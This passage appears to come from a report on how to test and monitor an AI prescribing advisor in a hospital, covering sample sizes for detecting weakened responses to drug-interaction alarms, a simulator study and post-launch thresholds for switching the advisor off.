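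For a few months before the trial, the hospital would record how every doctor responds to alarms without an advisor. The main outcome would be the share of real alarms that get an appropriate response. Experts would judge whether each response was appropriate without knowing which group the doctor was in. The trial should report responses to false alarms separately, because a measure that combines the two, as Ray and colleagues' does, can improve when doctors override every alarm.

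Comparing these shares in a working hospital can mislead, because the advisor changes which alarms fire. Suppose that doctors without the advisor get 100 real alarms and act on 60. With the advisor, they avoid 30 of the harmful orders they would have corrected after an alarm, so those alarms never fire. They now get 70 real alarms and act on 30. Their response rate falls from 60% to 43%, even though they are no less careful and the same 40 harmful orders go through. The trial should therefore also count harmful orders signed per 10,000 orders, whether or not an alarm fired. A simulation avoids this problem by giving every doctor the same alarms.

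### How many alarms the trial needs

Let p₁ be the response rate without the advisor and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

real alarms. For a fall from 60% to 50%, this is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385.

The formula assumes that responses to alarms are independent, but one doctor's responses tend to resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much of the variation in responses comes from differences between doctors. With m alarms per doctor, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many alarms. If m is 20 and ρ is 0.05, that factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 750 alarms, or 38 doctors.

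| Fall to detect | Real alarms per group, if independent | Real alarms per group, with 20 per doctor | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% to 50% | 385 | 750 | 38 |
| 60% to 55% | 1,530 | 2,980 | 150 |
| 20% to 15% | 900 | 1,760 | 88 |

The last row may be closer to real prescribing, where doctors override most alarms. Collecting more alarms from each doctor helps less than one might expect. With 40 alarms per doctor instead of 20, a trial under the first row's assumptions would still need 29 doctors per group.

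A study with four groups of 38 doctors would have 152 in total and about 3,000 real alarms, enough to detect a 10-point difference between any two groups. Showing that the protected display reduces the advisor's effect by 10 points would take about twice as many doctors, roughly 300, because that estimate combines the uncertainty of all four groups.

Identifying the real alarms would take the most work. If only 9% are real, each doctor must receive about 230 alarms to see 20 real ones, and experts must review about 35,000 in all. At two minutes each, that would take more than 1,100 hours. If the trial covered only severe alarms and half of them were real, the review would take about 200 hours. Hospitals therefore have a practical reason to reduce false alarms before they test an advisor.

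### Starting in a simulator

Researchers should test the advisor in a simulation first, partly because they would know in advance which alarms are real. Simulation is also the only acceptable way to give doctors bad advice deliberately. Fermilab's guide requires simulation tests with actual operators before any alarm system goes into use, including a check that operators have enough time to respond.

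Each doctor might handle 60 orders that raise an alarm, 20 of which involve a real hazard. The advisor would mention the hazard in eight of those 20 cases, say nothing about it in eight, and wrongly call the drug safe in four. It would also correctly call the drug safe in some of the false alarms, because helping doctors dismiss those is useful. A comparison group of doctors would handle the same orders without the advisor.

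An average over all 20 cases could hide the most important result. If doctors respond less to the alarm only when the advisor is silent, a 10-point fall in those eight cases lowers the average by just 4 points. Detecting that fall in the silent cases alone would require about 65 doctors in each group instead of 38.

The advisor should begin with a run of good advice so that doctors have time to form a habit, as in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 12 of the 40 later suggestions in that experiment were wrong. A good advisor would make fewer mistakes, and doctors would probably rely on it more. They would also be less watchful in a clinic than in an experiment. A simulation may therefore underestimate how much the advisor reduces doctors' attention to the alarm, so a reassuring result shouldn't replace the hospital trial.

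Doctors in Everett's trial spent more than ten minutes on each case and finished fewer than four on average, so the simulated orders would need to be much shorter and perhaps spread over several sessions. They would also need some time pressure to imitate a busy clinic.

### After launch

When the advisor goes into general use, the hospital should withhold it from a randomly chosen group of doctors, perhaps one in ten. Otherwise, the hospital couldn't tell whether a fall in alarm responses came from the advisor, an unusually busy winter, or a change in the alarm rules.

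The hospital would need to track at least these measures for both groups:

- the share of real, severe alarms that get an appropriate response
- harmful orders signed per 10,000 orders
- inappropriate overrides in which the advisor had said nothing or had called the drug safe
- the number of times the advisor interrupts per visit
- any alarm that appeared late, in altered wording or not at all

One failure of the last kind should be enough to switch off the advisor on prescribing screens until engineers find the cause. The other measures vary by chance, so they need thresholds.

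Suppose that doctors respond appropriately to 60% of real, severe alarms before launch, and that experts identify and review 200 of these alarms each month. The hospital could investigate if the rate is 53% or lower in any month, and switch the advisor off if it is 50% or lower. If the true rate stayed at 60%, chance would trigger an investigation in about 1 month in 40 and a switch-off in about 1 month in 400. If the true rate fell to 50%, the hospital would have a slightly better than even chance of switching the advisor off each month, and about a 90% chance of doing so within three months. These figures assume that the alarms are spread over many doctors. If a few doctors received most of them, false triggers would be more common.

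A hospital might reasonably choose a different threshold if the advisor prevents a lot of harm elsewhere. In the original example, 95 of every 10,000 orders raised a real alarm, so a 10-percentage-point fall in the response rate lets about 10 more harmful orders through. An advisor that prevents 30 other equally harmful orders is still worth having, and the hospital could keep it for treatment plans but silence it whenever a severe alarm is active.

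Before launch, the hospital should also practise switching the advisor off. Doctors who have relied on its interaction checks for a year may forget that nobody is running them while it is off, and may mistake an empty panel for a clean result.
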